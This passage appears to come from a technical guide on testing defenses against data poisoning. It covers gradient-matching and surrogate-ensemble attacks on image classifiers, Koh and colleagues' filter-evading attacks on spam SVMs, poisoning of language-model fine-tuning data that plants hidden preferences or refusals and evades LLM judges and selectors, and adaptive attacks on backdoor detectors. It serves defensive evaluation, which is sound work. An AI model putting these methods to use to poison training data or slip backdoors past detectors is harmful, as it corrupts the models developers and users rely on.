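Geiping and colleagues' method takes less compute because it does not simulate training. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a particular photo of an otter as a Labrador. The simplest way would be to add the photo to the training set with the label "Labrador", so that its gradient pushes the weights toward the wrong answer, but a person checking the data might notice. The attacker can instead alter some real Labrador photos, within a small limit per pixel, so that together they push the weights in the same direction.

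Let $g_t$ be the gradient that the otter would produce if its label were "Labrador", and $g_p$ the sum of the gradients from the altered Labradors with their correct labels. The attacker minimizes

$$1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\lVert g_t \rVert\, \lVert g_p \rVert}$$

This is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Geiping and colleagues compared only directions because the length of the gradient changes greatly during training, though matching length as well gave a stronger attack on small, thin networks. The attacker takes a trained clean network, keeps its weights fixed, and adjusts the altered photos for 250 steps. The attack repeats this from eight random starting points and keeps the best result.

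If the gradient of the victim's whole training set keeps pointing partly in the same direction as the gradient of the attacker's loss, and the training steps are small enough, ordinary training provably reduces the attacker's loss. But the attacker arranges this alignment for only one set of weights, and the victim passes through many others. In measurements on a ResNet-18, the two gradients still stayed aligned on average throughout training on poisoned data, whereas they became opposed when the network trained on clean data.

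The method saves time because it never unrolls training and works only with the poisoned images. Poisoning ImageNet took less than four GPU-hours using a public pretrained network. With 0.05% of the images altered by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch gave the target the attacker's intended wrong label 80% of the time.

The same shortcut can fail when the victim uses data augmentation, which many developers do by randomly cropping, shifting and flipping images during training. On CIFAR-10, poison made without augmentation succeeded in 100% of trials when the victim also trained without it, but in only 32.5% when the victim used it. When Geiping and colleagues applied the same random changes while making the poison, success recovered to 91%. Each figure came from only ten targets, and the standard error for the 32.5% was 12 points, but the difference is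 too large to be noise. If designers tested a defense that includes augmentation only against poison made without it, they would credit the defense with stopping an attack that works again after a small adjustment.

Feature collision, an older method that takes even less compute, alters training images so that the network's internal representation of them resembles that of the target. It assumes that this representation will hardly change when the victim trains. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, note that the attack therefore works only when the victim fine-tunes a pretrained model without updating the part that computes the representation, since updating it removes the collision.

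### Ensembles of surrogate models

Both MetaPoison and gradient matching calculate the poison on a surrogate model. The defender's model will have different weights, so poison fitted too closely to one surrogate may not work on it. Huang and colleagues found that MetaPoison was ineffective with a single surrogate, but its success rose as they added more and leveled off at about 24. They stopped the 24 models at different stages of training so that the poison would work both early and late in the defender's training run, and regularly restarted them from new random weights. Without the restarts, average success fell from 60% to 51%. The compute required grows in proportion to the number of surrogates.

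A larger ensemble does not help if its members are too alike. Geiping and colleagues made poison with different ensembles and tested it on three kinds of network, allowing changes of at most 8 brightness levels to 1% of CIFAR-10:

| Surrogates | Success on ResNet-18 | Success on MobileNet-V2 | Success on VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
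| Two of each network | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Quadrupling the number of ResNet-18s in the ensemble did not change success on VGG11, but including two VGG11s raised it to 35%. The evaluator should use the victim's architecture if the threat model gives it to the attacker, and otherwise include several plausible architectures in the ensemble. The surrogates should also include the defense, or a smooth replacement for it, because an ensemble of undefended models accounts for different random seeds and architectures but not for the defense's effect.

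Mujkanovic and colleagues found a way to use an ensemble with less compute. Against ProGNN, a defense that repairs the graph during training, their first poison worked only if the victim used the same random seed as the surrogate. They then trained several surrogates with different seeds and picked one at random for each step, so each step took no more compute than with a single surrogate. They also left out a compute-heavy part of ProGNN's training objective when training the surrogates, and this did not weaken the attack.

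### An illustrative budget

As an illustration with made-up round numbers, suppose one training run takes 1 GPU-hour and the evaluator wants 200 outer steps for each of 5 targets, averaged over 8 surrogates.

| Item | Retrain at every step | Use fixed surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Training surrogates | 200 × 5 × 8 = 8,000 GPU-hours | 8 GPU-hours |
| Making the poison | Included above | 5 targets × 1 hour = 5 GPU-hours |
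| Training victims to test it | Not counted | 5 targets × 8 victims = 40 GPU-hours |
| Total | 8,000 GPU-hours | 53 GPU-hours |

Testing the poison in the first column would add the same 40 runs. The fixed surrogates reduce the attack's compute about 150-fold, and training the victims then accounts for three quarters of the total. The evaluator could save 35 hours by training one victim per target, but the result would be much less reliable. Huang and colleagues found that success varied widely between target images even within a class, and trained six victims for each of ten targets. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues trained eight per target on CIFAR-10 but only one on ImageNet, where each run took far more compute.

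If the defense makes training ten times slower, the surrogates take 80 hours and the victims 400, for a total of at least 485. Training the surrogates without the defense would save only 72 hours, and the attack would no longer be adaptive.

The budget also covers only one version of the attack. An evaluator who tries ten versions, making poison for all five targets and training all 40 victims each time, needs 458 hours for the original defense. Training only one victim per target for each version takes 108 hours, including the surrogates, and a full test of the best version adds 45 hours. That full test needs new targets, because the best version may have done well on the old ones by luck. Geiping and colleagues tuned their attack on one set of randomly chosen cases and reported results on another, and they recommended that later researchers draw new cases too.

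These substitutes do not solve the problem for models that take a lot of compute to train even once. If one training run of a language model takes 1,000 GPU-hours, testing the poison on 40 victims takes 40,000, however little compute the attacker used to make it. Evaluators could test a smaller model instead, but image experiments show that the result may not carry over. In *Witches' Brew*, two feature-collision attacks succeeded 53% and 79% of the time against a six-layer network trained from scratch, but only 1% and 4% of the time against a ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 test allowed smaller changes to the images, which may explain part of the drop, but gradient matching succeeded about 90% of the time under the same limits. Tests on the small network alone would have suggested that all three attacks were worth using. Testing at two or more sizes gives some indication of whether a result holds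 as the model grows, but cannot guarantee it for a model many times larger.

### Testing in stages

Evaluators can save compute by first running attacks that need little of it, because a single successful attack is enough to refute a defense's claim. For example, Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defenses for graph networks, sorted them into categories, and chose seven, usually the most cited in each category, before running any experiments. Their adaptive attacks reduced measured robustness by 40% on average compared with the attacks researchers normally used. Almost half of the seven did worse than an undefended graph network.

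One recommended procedure for attacking a graph defense starts with links copied from an attack on a similar model, or with a simple search that tries each possible change and keeps the most harmful. Next comes an attack that uses a single gradient calculation, which is quick enough for testing ideas, followed by stronger attacks that take many steps. For poisoning, the recommended attack unrolls the training, because this almost always beat reusing links from an attack on a finished model. The evaluator then fixes any parts of the defense that spoil the gradient, chooses a better objective and tunes the attack's settings. In one case, switching from the Adam optimizer to plain gradient descent made the attack stronger.

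A first working attack on Jaccard-GCN, a defense that deletes links between dissimilar items, took about half an hour of a researcher's time, and one on SVD-GCN took three days. Most of the experiments take a few hours to reproduce on the researchers' GPUs, but those on two of the defenses would probably take several GPU-days.

Mujkanovic and colleagues also published the altered graphs from their attacks, which can serve as a first test of a new defense without a new attack. A designer trains the defense on these graphs, and if any one of them removes its advantage, the defense is not robust in the worst case. Image researchers can do something similar with the poisoned CIFAR-10 images released with *MetaPoison* and *Witches' Brew*.

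Passing such a test is much weaker evidence than failing it. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the strongest attack on a model was the one designed for it. The collection could be misleading for a new kind of defense, as it was for SVD-GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues scored robustness so that 0 is the performance of a network that ignores the links and 1 is perfect accuracy. SVD-GCN scored 0.14 against the most damaging poisoned graph made for any other model, while the undefended network's worst score was 0.10. This would have suggested that SVD-GCN was an improvement, but it scored only 0.02 against the attack built for it.

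## Testing a filtering defense

An attacker who faces a filter must keep the poison under the filter's cutoff and still damage the model trained on it. Koh and colleagues did this for five common filters and explained each step in enough detail that an evaluator can adapt the method to other filters.

Their defender trains a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that draws a straight boundary between two classes. With spam labeled $y = +1$ and legitimate mail (ham) labeled $y = -1$, the SVM minimizes the hinge loss

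$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = \max(0,\; 1 - y\,\theta^\top x)$$

plus a regularization term that keeps the weights small. An email that lies well inside its own side of the boundary has zero loss. The loss grows steadily for emails that are too close to the boundary or on the wrong side.

### Five filters and their scores

Each filter gives every training example an anomaly score. The defender fits the filter to the whole training set, including the poison, and discards the highest-scoring 5% of each class. In the table, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages of the two classes, $\mu_y$ is the average of the example's own class, $\theta_0$ is a model trained on the unfiltered data, and $V$ holds a small set of directions that account for 95% of the data's squared magnitude.

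| Filter | Score | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class center (L2) | $\lVert x - \mu_y \rVert_2$ | Examples far from the average of their class |
| Slab | $\lvert (\mu_+ - \mu_-)^\top (x - \mu_y) \rvert$ | Examples far from their class average along the line between the two averages |
| Training loss | $\ell(\theta_0; x, y)$ | Examples that the unfiltered model fits badly |
| Low-rank projection (SVD) | $\lVert (I - VV^\top)\,x \rVert_2$ | Examples that lie largely outside the main directions of the data |
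| Nearest neighbors (k-NN) | Distance to the fifth-nearest example | Isolated examples |

The L2 and slab filters can rank the same two emails in opposite orders. Suppose each email is represented by the counts of two words, with the average ham email at (0, 0) and the average spam email at (4, 0). A spam email at (4, 10) is 10 units from the spam average, but its slab score is 0 because it differs from that average only in the second word, which has the same average count in both classes. A spam email at (10, 0) is only 6 units from the spam average, but its slab score is 24.

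Koh and colleagues ran each of the five filters against the same 3% poison and counted only the lowest resulting error, so an attack that raised the error to 25% under four filters and 10% under the fifth would score 10%. This rule suits an attacker who does not know which filter the defender uses. If the attacker does know, the damage may be greater than reported, since poison made for one filter has fewer constraints to satisfy.

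An evaluator planning an attack needs to know how much a few added examples can change a filter's scores. An email's k-NN score changes completely if five other emails are added close to it, whereas 124 poisoned emails among 4,261 barely change the class averages that the L2 and slab filters use. Koh and colleagues therefore used different methods against the sensitive filters and the stable ones.

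### Placing the poison in tight groups

Suppose an attacker submits one unusual email. All its neighbors are far away, so the k-NN filter discards it. If the attacker instead submits 60 copies, the fifth-nearest neighbor of each copy is at distance zero, and the filter scores them as normal.

Grouping also helps the attacker evade the SVD and training-loss filters. The defender calculates the main directions from data that include the 60 copies, so those directions are more likely to cover them. Similarly, a model trained on all the data reduces its total loss 60 times as much by fitting the group as by fitting a single email, so it will tend to fit the group, and the poison's loss will be low.

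A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy and still keep the copies close together. Having to spread poison over many locations would be a more serious problem for the attacker, but Koh and colleagues proved that a strong attack doesn't require this, at least for two-class SVMs and logistic regression.

The theorem assumes that the filter accepts a fixed region that is convex within each class, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted examples of the same class contains only accepted examples. Under those conditions, any model that an attacker can produce with a given number of poisoned examples can also be produced by placing that number or fewer at just two points, one in each class.

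Poison affects an SVM's trained weights only through the sum of its gradients. A poisoned email with positive hinge loss contributes the gradient $-yx$, which is its word counts with a sign that depends on its label. Two spam emails at (2, 0) and (0, 4) together contribute the same gradient as two copies of their average, (1, 2). If the filter accepts both emails, it also accepts their average, because the set of spam emails it accepts is convex. The attacker can therefore replace all the poisoned spam with copies of one email, and do the same with the poisoned ham. Emails exactly on the edge of the margin may contribute only a fraction of their gradient, so the theorem allows fractional numbers of copies, which an attacker has to round.

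The L2, slab, training-loss and SVD filters all accept convex regions. The k-NN filter does not, but two tight groups of poisoned points still evade it. The theorem also doesn't account for the accepted region moving when the defender refits the filter to the new poison. Koh and colleagues argue that grouping the poison usually moves the region in the attacker's favor, which is plausible but not part of the proof. With more classes the attacker needs more points, up to $k(k-1)$ for an SVM with $k$ classes, or 90 for ten classes.

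### Searching only where the filter accepts

Grouping does not get poison past the L2 and slab filters. Against these, Koh and colleagues made the filter a constraint on the search. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the region that both filters accept, the attacker solves

$$\max_{D_p \subseteq \mathcal{F}}\; L\big(\hat\theta;\, D_{\text{test}}\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p)$$

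Here $L$ is the average loss, with regularization added in the training problem. This is the bilevel problem again, with a constraint. A discarded email gives the attacker no gradient, but the constraint avoids this difficulty because every candidate in $\mathcal{F}$ passes the filter and so affects the model.

The formula simplifies the problem by replacing the error rate with the hinge loss, which is easier to optimize, and by assuming that the filter discards no clean emails. This assumption favors the defender because it ignores attacks that cause the filter to discard especially useful clean data.

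In principle, the attacker should refit the filter and recalculate $\mathcal{F}$ after each change to the poison. This matters little at 3% poison, and the attacks below calculated $\mathcal{F}$ only once, from the clean data. The defender still fitted the filter to the clean and poisoned data together. Refitting matters more when there is more poison. On MNIST-1-7 with 30% poison, one attack raised the error by 1.1 percentage points without refitting and by 7.5 points with it, because that much poison can rotate the line between the class averages, which the slab filter depends on.

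The search also produces fractional word counts, but an email cannot contain 0.3 of a word. The attacker can round at random, so that 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. This preserves the average but adds distance, because the square of 0.3 is 0.09 while the expected square after rounding is 0.3. Over the 5,116 words in the Enron data, these increases can push an email past the L2 cutoff. Koh and colleagues limited the expected squared distance after rounding, which raised test error a few points more than plain rounding did. They also submitted two or three copies of each rounded email, because random rounding spreads the poisoned emails apart.

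### The KKT attack

The bilevel problem is hard partly because the attacker does not know which weights to aim for. In Koh and colleagues' fastest attack, the attacker first picks the weights they want the defender to learn, called decoy parameters, and then solves for poison that makes those weights optimal. This attack is called the KKT attack after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which identify solutions to optimization problems.

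Let $\theta_d$ be the decoy parameters, $n$ the number of clean emails and $\lambda$ the regularization strength. Up to a small rescaling of the regularization, the defender minimizes

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(\theta;x,y) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

This function is convex, so $\theta_d$ is the minimum exactly when the gradient there is zero. (The hinge loss has a corner where the gradient is undefined, and a slightly more general condition covers it.) By the two-point theorem, the attacker can use $\epsilon_+ n$ copies of one spam email $x_+$ and $\epsilon_- n$ copies of one ham email $x_-$. Each copy contributes the gradient $-yx$, so the condition becomes

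$$\lambda\theta_d + g_c - \epsilon_+ x_+ + \epsilon_- x_- = 0$$

$g_c$ is the average gradient of the clean emails at $\theta_d$. It does not depend on the poison, so the attacker calculates it once for each decoy and does not have to retrain a model while searching for poison. The poison has to cancel the pull that the clean data and the regularization exert away from the decoy. For example, suppose the pull on the weight of the word "invoice" is 0.06 and the attacker uses the whole 3% budget on spam. Each poisoned email must contain "invoice" twice, because 0.03 × 2 = 0.06.

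There may be no accepted email that cancels the pull on every word, so the attacker gets as close as possible:

$$\min_{x_+,\,x_-}\; \lVert \lambda\theta_d + g_c - \epsilon_+ x_+ + \epsilon_- x_- \rVert^2$$

subject to both emails lying in $\mathcal{F}$, to $\theta_d^\top x_+ \le 1$ and $\theta_d^\top x_- \ge -1$, which ensure that the poison still exerts a pull, and to $\epsilon_+ + \epsilon_- = 0.03$. For a fixed split between spam and ham, this is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. Koh and colleagues tried seven splits, from all spam to all ham.

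Decoy parameters also make the training-loss filter easier to evade. The filter's scores depend on the trained model, which depends on the poison, so an attacker who required low loss under the current model could never move the model far. With a decoy, the attacker knows roughly where the model will end up and can require the poison to have low loss there. The poison then has low loss when the defender applies the filter, because training has moved the defender's model to fit it.

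A good decoy has high test error but fits the clean training data reasonably well, since 3% poison cannot hold a model at weights that fit that data badly. To find candidates, Koh and colleagues selected test emails by their loss, flipped their labels, added up to 33 copies of each to the clean data and trained a model on the result. They used the relabeled emails only to find decoys, not as poison. The search produced 99 decoys for Enron. They dropped any that had lower test error and higher training loss than another, which left 48, and attacked with each in turn. Attacks that aimed for an extreme decoy and fell short sometimes did more damage than attacks that reached a modest one.

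### The influence and min-max attacks

The influence attack needs no decoy. It starts with relabeled clean emails and repeatedly moves them in the direction that most increases the test loss, using the gradient from the general bilevel problem. For a convex model, the missing factor in that gradient has a known form:

$$\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial x} = -M^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell(\hat\theta;x,y)}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

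up to a constant, where $M$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. After each step, the attacker moves any poisoned email that has left $\mathcal{F}$ to the nearest point inside it. The hinge loss consists of straight lines, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and the formula gives poor directions. Koh and colleagues therefore used a slightly smoothed version during the search.

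Koh and colleagues added the step back into $\mathcal{F}$ to a previously published gradient attack of this type, because the filters would otherwise have easily caught the poison. The modified attack never raised the Enron error above 10%. It optimized all 124 emails separately, which left them scattered. Grouping, smoothing and better rounding raised the error to about 18%. An evaluator who only added the step back into $\mathcal{F}$ to a published attack would have underestimated the damage by nearly half.

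The min-max attack assumes that test emails resemble the clean training emails, so the test loss is close to the loss on the clean training data. That loss cannot exceed the total loss on the clean and poisoned data combined, apart from a small scaling factor. The attacker maximizes this total while the defender minimizes it, so the attacker can solve both problems together and build the whole attack in one pass. At each step, the attacker finds the email that the current model fits worst among those the filter accepts, updates the model on it, and, after an initial warm-up, adds it to the poison.

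Used alone, this method can produce poison that the model fits badly while still fitting the clean data well. The total loss is then high, but the training-loss filter removes the poison. The basic version reached only 10.0% error against that filter. When Koh and colleagues also required each poisoned email to have low loss under a decoy, the error rose to 23.7%.

### How much damage the attacks did

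The clean error is 2.9% on Enron and 11.9% on IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews labeled positive or negative. With 3% poison and the weakest result over the five filters, the errors rose as follows:

| Attack | Enron test error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron | IMDB test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes | Too slow to run |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds | 27.8% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes | 29.2% |

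Each filter discarded more Enron emails than the attacker had added, yet the error rose to as much as eight times its clean level. The KKT attack was more than 600 times as fast as the influence attack at reaching 17% error, even though it ran on two processor cores and the influence attack also had a GPU. The min-max attack took 28 minutes to process its first decoy, which already produced an error of 23.0%. An evaluator who ran only the influence attack for an hour would not have reached 17% error and would have overestimated how well the filters worked.

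The attacker's ability to write the poisoned emails mattered. Koh and colleagues also tried a label-flipping attack, in which the attacker mislabels real emails but cannot change their content. Even when the attacker could choose emails from the test set itself and faced only the L2 filter, the error rose by only 2 percentage points. None of the existing attacks they tried evaded the filters, so a designer who relied on those attacks could have reported in good faith that filtering works.

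The L2 filter was essential in these experiments, because without a limit on distance an attacker can place an email far enough away to change the model arbitrarily. The slab and training-loss filters each reduced the error by a few points on Enron. Removing the k-NN and SVD filters would not have changed the attacks' effectiveness. When a defense combines several filters, an evaluator can remove them one at a time to find out whether the defense depends on all of them.

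### Where the attacks fell short

At 3% poison, the influence attack failed on MNIST-1-7 but raised the error from 1% to 8% on Dogfish, which has 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. The ease of attack seems to depend on the data. Koh and colleagues speculate that Enron and IMDB are more vulnerable because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate.

The attack's failure on MNIST-1-7 does not show that it was weak, because *Certified Defenses* proves that poisoning cannot do much damage there at this budget. The slab filter contributes to this protection, since 1% poison would have raised the error to 4% without it. At 30% poison, however, the influence attack was clearly too weak. It raised the error by at most 7.5 points, while the specialized attack in *Certified Defenses* raised it by 39. Koh and colleagues suggest that poor tuning or a poor starting point may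 explain the gap. Without the specialized attack for comparison, the 7.5-point increase could have been mistaken for evidence that the filters work against 30% poison.

Koh and colleagues tested attackers who are wrong about how the defender trains. They made the poison for one training recipe and then changed the defender's recipe in three ways.

Koh and colleagues first varied the regularization strength from a tenth to ten times the expected value. With the L2 filter and the weakest regularization, the influence attack fell below 10% error, but the min-max attack still reached 22%. Stronger regularization generally made the poison more harmful under this filter, even though regularization limits how far any single example can move a model. Their explanation is that a heavily regularized model cannot fit both the poison and the clean data, so it fits the clean data worse. Stronger regularization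 sometimes helped the training-loss filter, because the altered model no longer fitted some of the poison.

They then had the defender train with a single pass through the data instead of finding the exact optimum. In a separate test, the defender used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss. The attacks remained effective against four of the filters, but the training-loss filter regained much of its effectiveness in both tests. Only this filter's scores depend on the trained model, so poison that scores just under the cutoff for one model may exceed it for another.

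This recovery is weak grounds for recommending the training-loss filter. The defender gains only when the attacker guesses the recipe wrong, and an evaluator who follows Kerckhoffs's rule would give the attacker the correct recipe. Koh and colleagues also suggest that an attacker unsure of the recipe should leave a margin by aiming for a lower loss than the cutoff requires. A designer who claims this filter works should test it against poison made with such a margin.

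All these attacks assume that the defender's training finds the single best set of weights. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee this, and Koh and colleagues left open whether the attacks would work on neural networks.

### Filters on language-model training data

Developers fine-tune language models to follow instructions, using thousands of example requests and responses. They filter these examples, which often come from vendors, volunteers or other models. Text has no convex region to search, so an attacker can generate many candidate responses and keep those that the filter accepts, instead of solving a constrained optimization problem.

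Some filters fail even when the attacker does not do this. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes poison that makes a model refuse certain requests, and tests a filter that removes high-loss examples on the theory that models learn their ordinary task faster than the poison. The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Discarding the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, no better than discarding half at random. A refusal is easier for a model to learn than a full answer, so its loss is not especially high. The poison in Koh and colleagues' emails did not stand out by its loss either, but that attack used a decoy and this one did not.

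*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests three text anomaly detectors on a mix of 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset. Each detector was applied to the instructions, the responses and both together, and flagged 2% of the examples each time. Most of these combinations found no poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 (F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are poison with the share of poison that the detector flags, and 1 is perfect). A filter that misses most of the poison in a test like this is already unreliable, so adaptive attacks are mainly useful for testing filters that pass.

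In tests by Draganov and colleagues, a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge both caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset that contains a conspicuous trigger word. A judge given a detailed description of the attack also caught every example from two attacks that hide information in ordinary-looking answers. These results make it less likely that badly built filters caused the later failures.

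To make the poison for Phantom Transfer, Draganov and colleagues told one model to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while answering general questions concisely. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target. They then gave a second model an explanation of the attack, had it rate each remaining answer three times, and deleted any answer in which it detected even slight favor toward the target. The remaining answers included "59°" to a question about converting temperatures. Other models trained on this data still came to name the target when asked for their favorites.

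The defender's judge was the same model the attacker had used for screening, and it also had a full description of the attack. It flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, and the word-frequency filter did no better. This result is partly expected, because the poison had already passed a nearly identical judge. An attacker who knows which judge the defender uses can screen against it in the same way, so this is a fair adaptive test of that filter. It is weaker evidence about a judge that the attacker cannot run.

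Two other defenses weakened the attack. In the first, Draganov and colleagues rewrote every response with another model. Some of the resulting reductions were large, although they describe them as marginal. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the rate at which the model named Reagan as a favorite fell from 78% to 24%, but the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. The second defense was a classifier trained on poisoned examples for the same targets as the attack, an advantage that no real defender would have. It stopped the attack completely for Stalin but left the rate between 34% and 56% for the other three targets. Four filters that look for outliers or clusters in numerical representations of the text did not stop any of the attacks.

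These results are not comparable with Koh and colleagues' 3%, because every example in the Phantom Transfer datasets is poisoned by default. A filter that looks for unusual examples therefore has no clean ones to compare them with. The attack's success also depended on the share of poisoned examples in the training data, so it might be much weaker if a supplier provided only a small part of that data. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human readers would notice a pattern.

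*Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a closer parallel to Koh and colleagues' experiments. It studies selectors, which score every example and keep only the best for training. The data supplier can score examples with a copy of the selector but cannot see which ones the developer finally keeps. For each instruction, the supplier generates several harmful responses and submits the highest-scoring one that still carries the harmful content. The paper measures the attack's success by the enrichment factor, which is the share of poison in the selected data divided by its share in the whole pool. If a tenth of the pool is poison, an enrichment factor of 6 means that 60% of the training data is poison.

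| Selector | Harm the poison teaches | Enrichment without adaptation | Enrichment with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFD (favors difficult examples) | Refusing harmless requests | 1.21 | 6.07 |
| DEITA (favors high-quality examples) | Refusing harmless requests | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| DEITA | False facts | Not tested | 3.64 |
| DEITA | Insecure code | Not tested | 6.67 |
| IFD | Insecure code | Not tested | 0 |

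The first row isolates the effect of adapting the poison to the selector. Without adaptation, IFD selected poison at a rate slightly above its share of the pool. After adaptation, the model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 0% to 94%, while its score on a general ability test fell only from 73.2 to 73.0. Enrichment still exceeded 10 in a test where poison made up 1% of the pool, so the attacker does not need to supply much of the data.

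Ren and colleagues call a pairing such as DEITA and refusals immune because the selector dilutes the poison. But adaptation more than tripled the enrichment for that pairing, from 0.27 to 0.93, just below the value of 1 at which the selector stops helping. The supplier made only one round of candidates and did not use the scores to improve them. Repeating the process might raise the enrichment past 1, so this immunity is less secure than the 1% refusal rate suggests. The enrichment of zero for IFD and insecure code is much further from that threshold.

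Ren and colleagues also propose a defense. It flags suppliers whose examples the selector picks far more often than chance would explain, then keeps only examples that two dissimilar selectors both rank highly. On a larger model, it cut the enrichment of insecure code under DEITA from 6.67 to 0 and that of false facts from 3.59 to 0.67. They report that it also held against an attacker who knew about it and ranked candidates by the combined criterion. Combining filters did not protect Koh and colleagues' defender, because very harmful emails could still pass the L2, slab and training-loss filters together. Requiring two selectors to agree works only if few harmful examples score well on both, and an attacker who generates more candidates is more likely to find one that does.

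## Testing a backdoor detector

Most of the filters in the previous section examine only the training examples. A backdoor detector usually needs a trained model as well, because it searches for traces that a trigger leaves in how the model works. To recognize a trace, the designers have to assume something about what backdoors do. Suppose a small gray square appears only in pictures labeled "bird". It could be a trigger or dust on the photographer's lens, and it is impossible to tell which from the pictures alone. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) makes the general point that finding poisoned examples without any assumption is an ill-defined task. Every backdoor defense therefore rests on an assumption, stated or not, and an adaptive attacker looks for a backdoor that violates it.

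### What detectors assume

| What the detector examines | Example | Assumption | How an attacker might violate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering | Poisoned examples form a separate group in the model's internal features | Make poisoned and clean examples produce similar features |
| A trained model | Neural Cleanse | An unusually small change to any input produces the attacker's label | Use a trigger that covers the whole image |
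| Inputs at test time | STRIP | A triggered input keeps the same prediction when mixed with other images | Use a weaker trigger |

Spectral Signatures starts by training a network on the untrusted data. For each image $i$, the defender records the internal representation $z_i$, which is the list of numbers that one of the network's last layers produces. Within each class, the defender finds the direction $v$ in which the representations vary most, and scores each image by its distance from the class average $\bar z$ along that direction:

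$$\tau_i = \big((z_i - \bar z)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender deletes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times the number of poisoned images they expect, and trains a new network on the rest. The method relies on the network amplifying features that help it predict a label, and a trigger predicts the target label very well.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proved a condition under which this works. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the class that is poison, $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ the average representations of the clean and poisoned images, and $\sigma^2$ a limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If

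$$\lVert \mu_c - \mu_p \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

then a cutoff exists that misplaces less than a share $\varepsilon$ of each group. With 150 poisoned images in a class of 5,150, $\varepsilon$ is 2.9%, so the two averages must be about 14$\sigma$ apart. With 500 in a class of 5,500, about 8$\sigma$ is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work with a smaller gap. It does suggest three things for an attacker to try: bring the averages closer together, spread the poison out, or use less of it.

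*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced Activation Clustering, which splits the representations of each class into two groups. The clustering algorithm produces two groups even when the data is clean, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. One way is to compare their sizes, since clean classes tend to split roughly in half. Another is to train a new model without the suspicious group and see how it classifies the images in that group. If the group contains stickered stop signs that the attacker labeled as speed limits, the new model will mostly classify them as stop signs. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the method put more than 99% of the poison in a different group from the clean data.

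For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that works as a trigger. Tan and Shokri (2019) explain in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* that a class that needs a far smaller change than the others probably has a backdoor. STRIP instead checks inputs as they arrive by overlaying clean images on each one. A strong trigger keeps forcing the same prediction, so unusually steady predictions are suspicious.

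### Blurring the clusters with poisoned data alone

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) challenged the assumption behind Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Their attacker alters a few training images but does not control training.

They offer two explanations for why poisoned images usually form their own cluster. The model may respond so strongly to the trigger that the response outweighs everything else in the picture. It may also learn the trigger as a separate shortcut that has little to do with recognizing objects. In either case, the attacker needs to stop the model from relying on the trigger alone.

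Qi and colleagues therefore put the trigger on images from every class but change only some of the labels to the target class. The relabeled images, called payload images, plant the backdoor. The rest, called regularization images, keep their correct labels. A model that relied on the trigger alone would misclassify the regularization images, so it has to take the rest of the picture into account. Its internal representations of the poisoned images then look more like those of clean images.

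The regularization images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses a faint, incomplete trigger in training and the full one at test time. In Adap-Blend, the trigger is a picture blended over the whole image. Qi and colleagues cut it into 16 pieces and gave each poisoned image a random half of them at 15% opacity, then used all 16 at 20% opacity at test time. In Adap-Patch, each poisoned image carries one of four partly transparent patches, and the test images carry two opaque ones. The varied triggers also scatter the poisoned images, which makes them harder to find as a group.

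Most of the experiments train a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 150 payload images, which is 0.3% of the 50,000 training images. The attacker alters existing images, so the total stays the same. Adap-Blend also alters 150 regularization images, bringing the altered share to 0.6%, and Adap-Patch alters 300, bringing it to 0.9%. Qi and colleagues also tested two later detectors from the same family, SCAn and SPECTRE. Each cell below gives the share of payload images that the detector removed, followed by the attack success rate after retraining.

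| Attack | Success with no detector | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend (fixed) | 89.0% | 53.8%, 58.6% | 0%, 87.8% | 0%, 87.8% | 96.4%, 5.7% |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3%, 62.0% | 0%, 76.0% | 0%, 78.2% | 6.9%, 69.0% |
| BadNets patch (fixed) | 99.9% | 98.0%, 1.3% | 100%, 1.1% | 99.1%, 1.0% | 100%, 0.8% |
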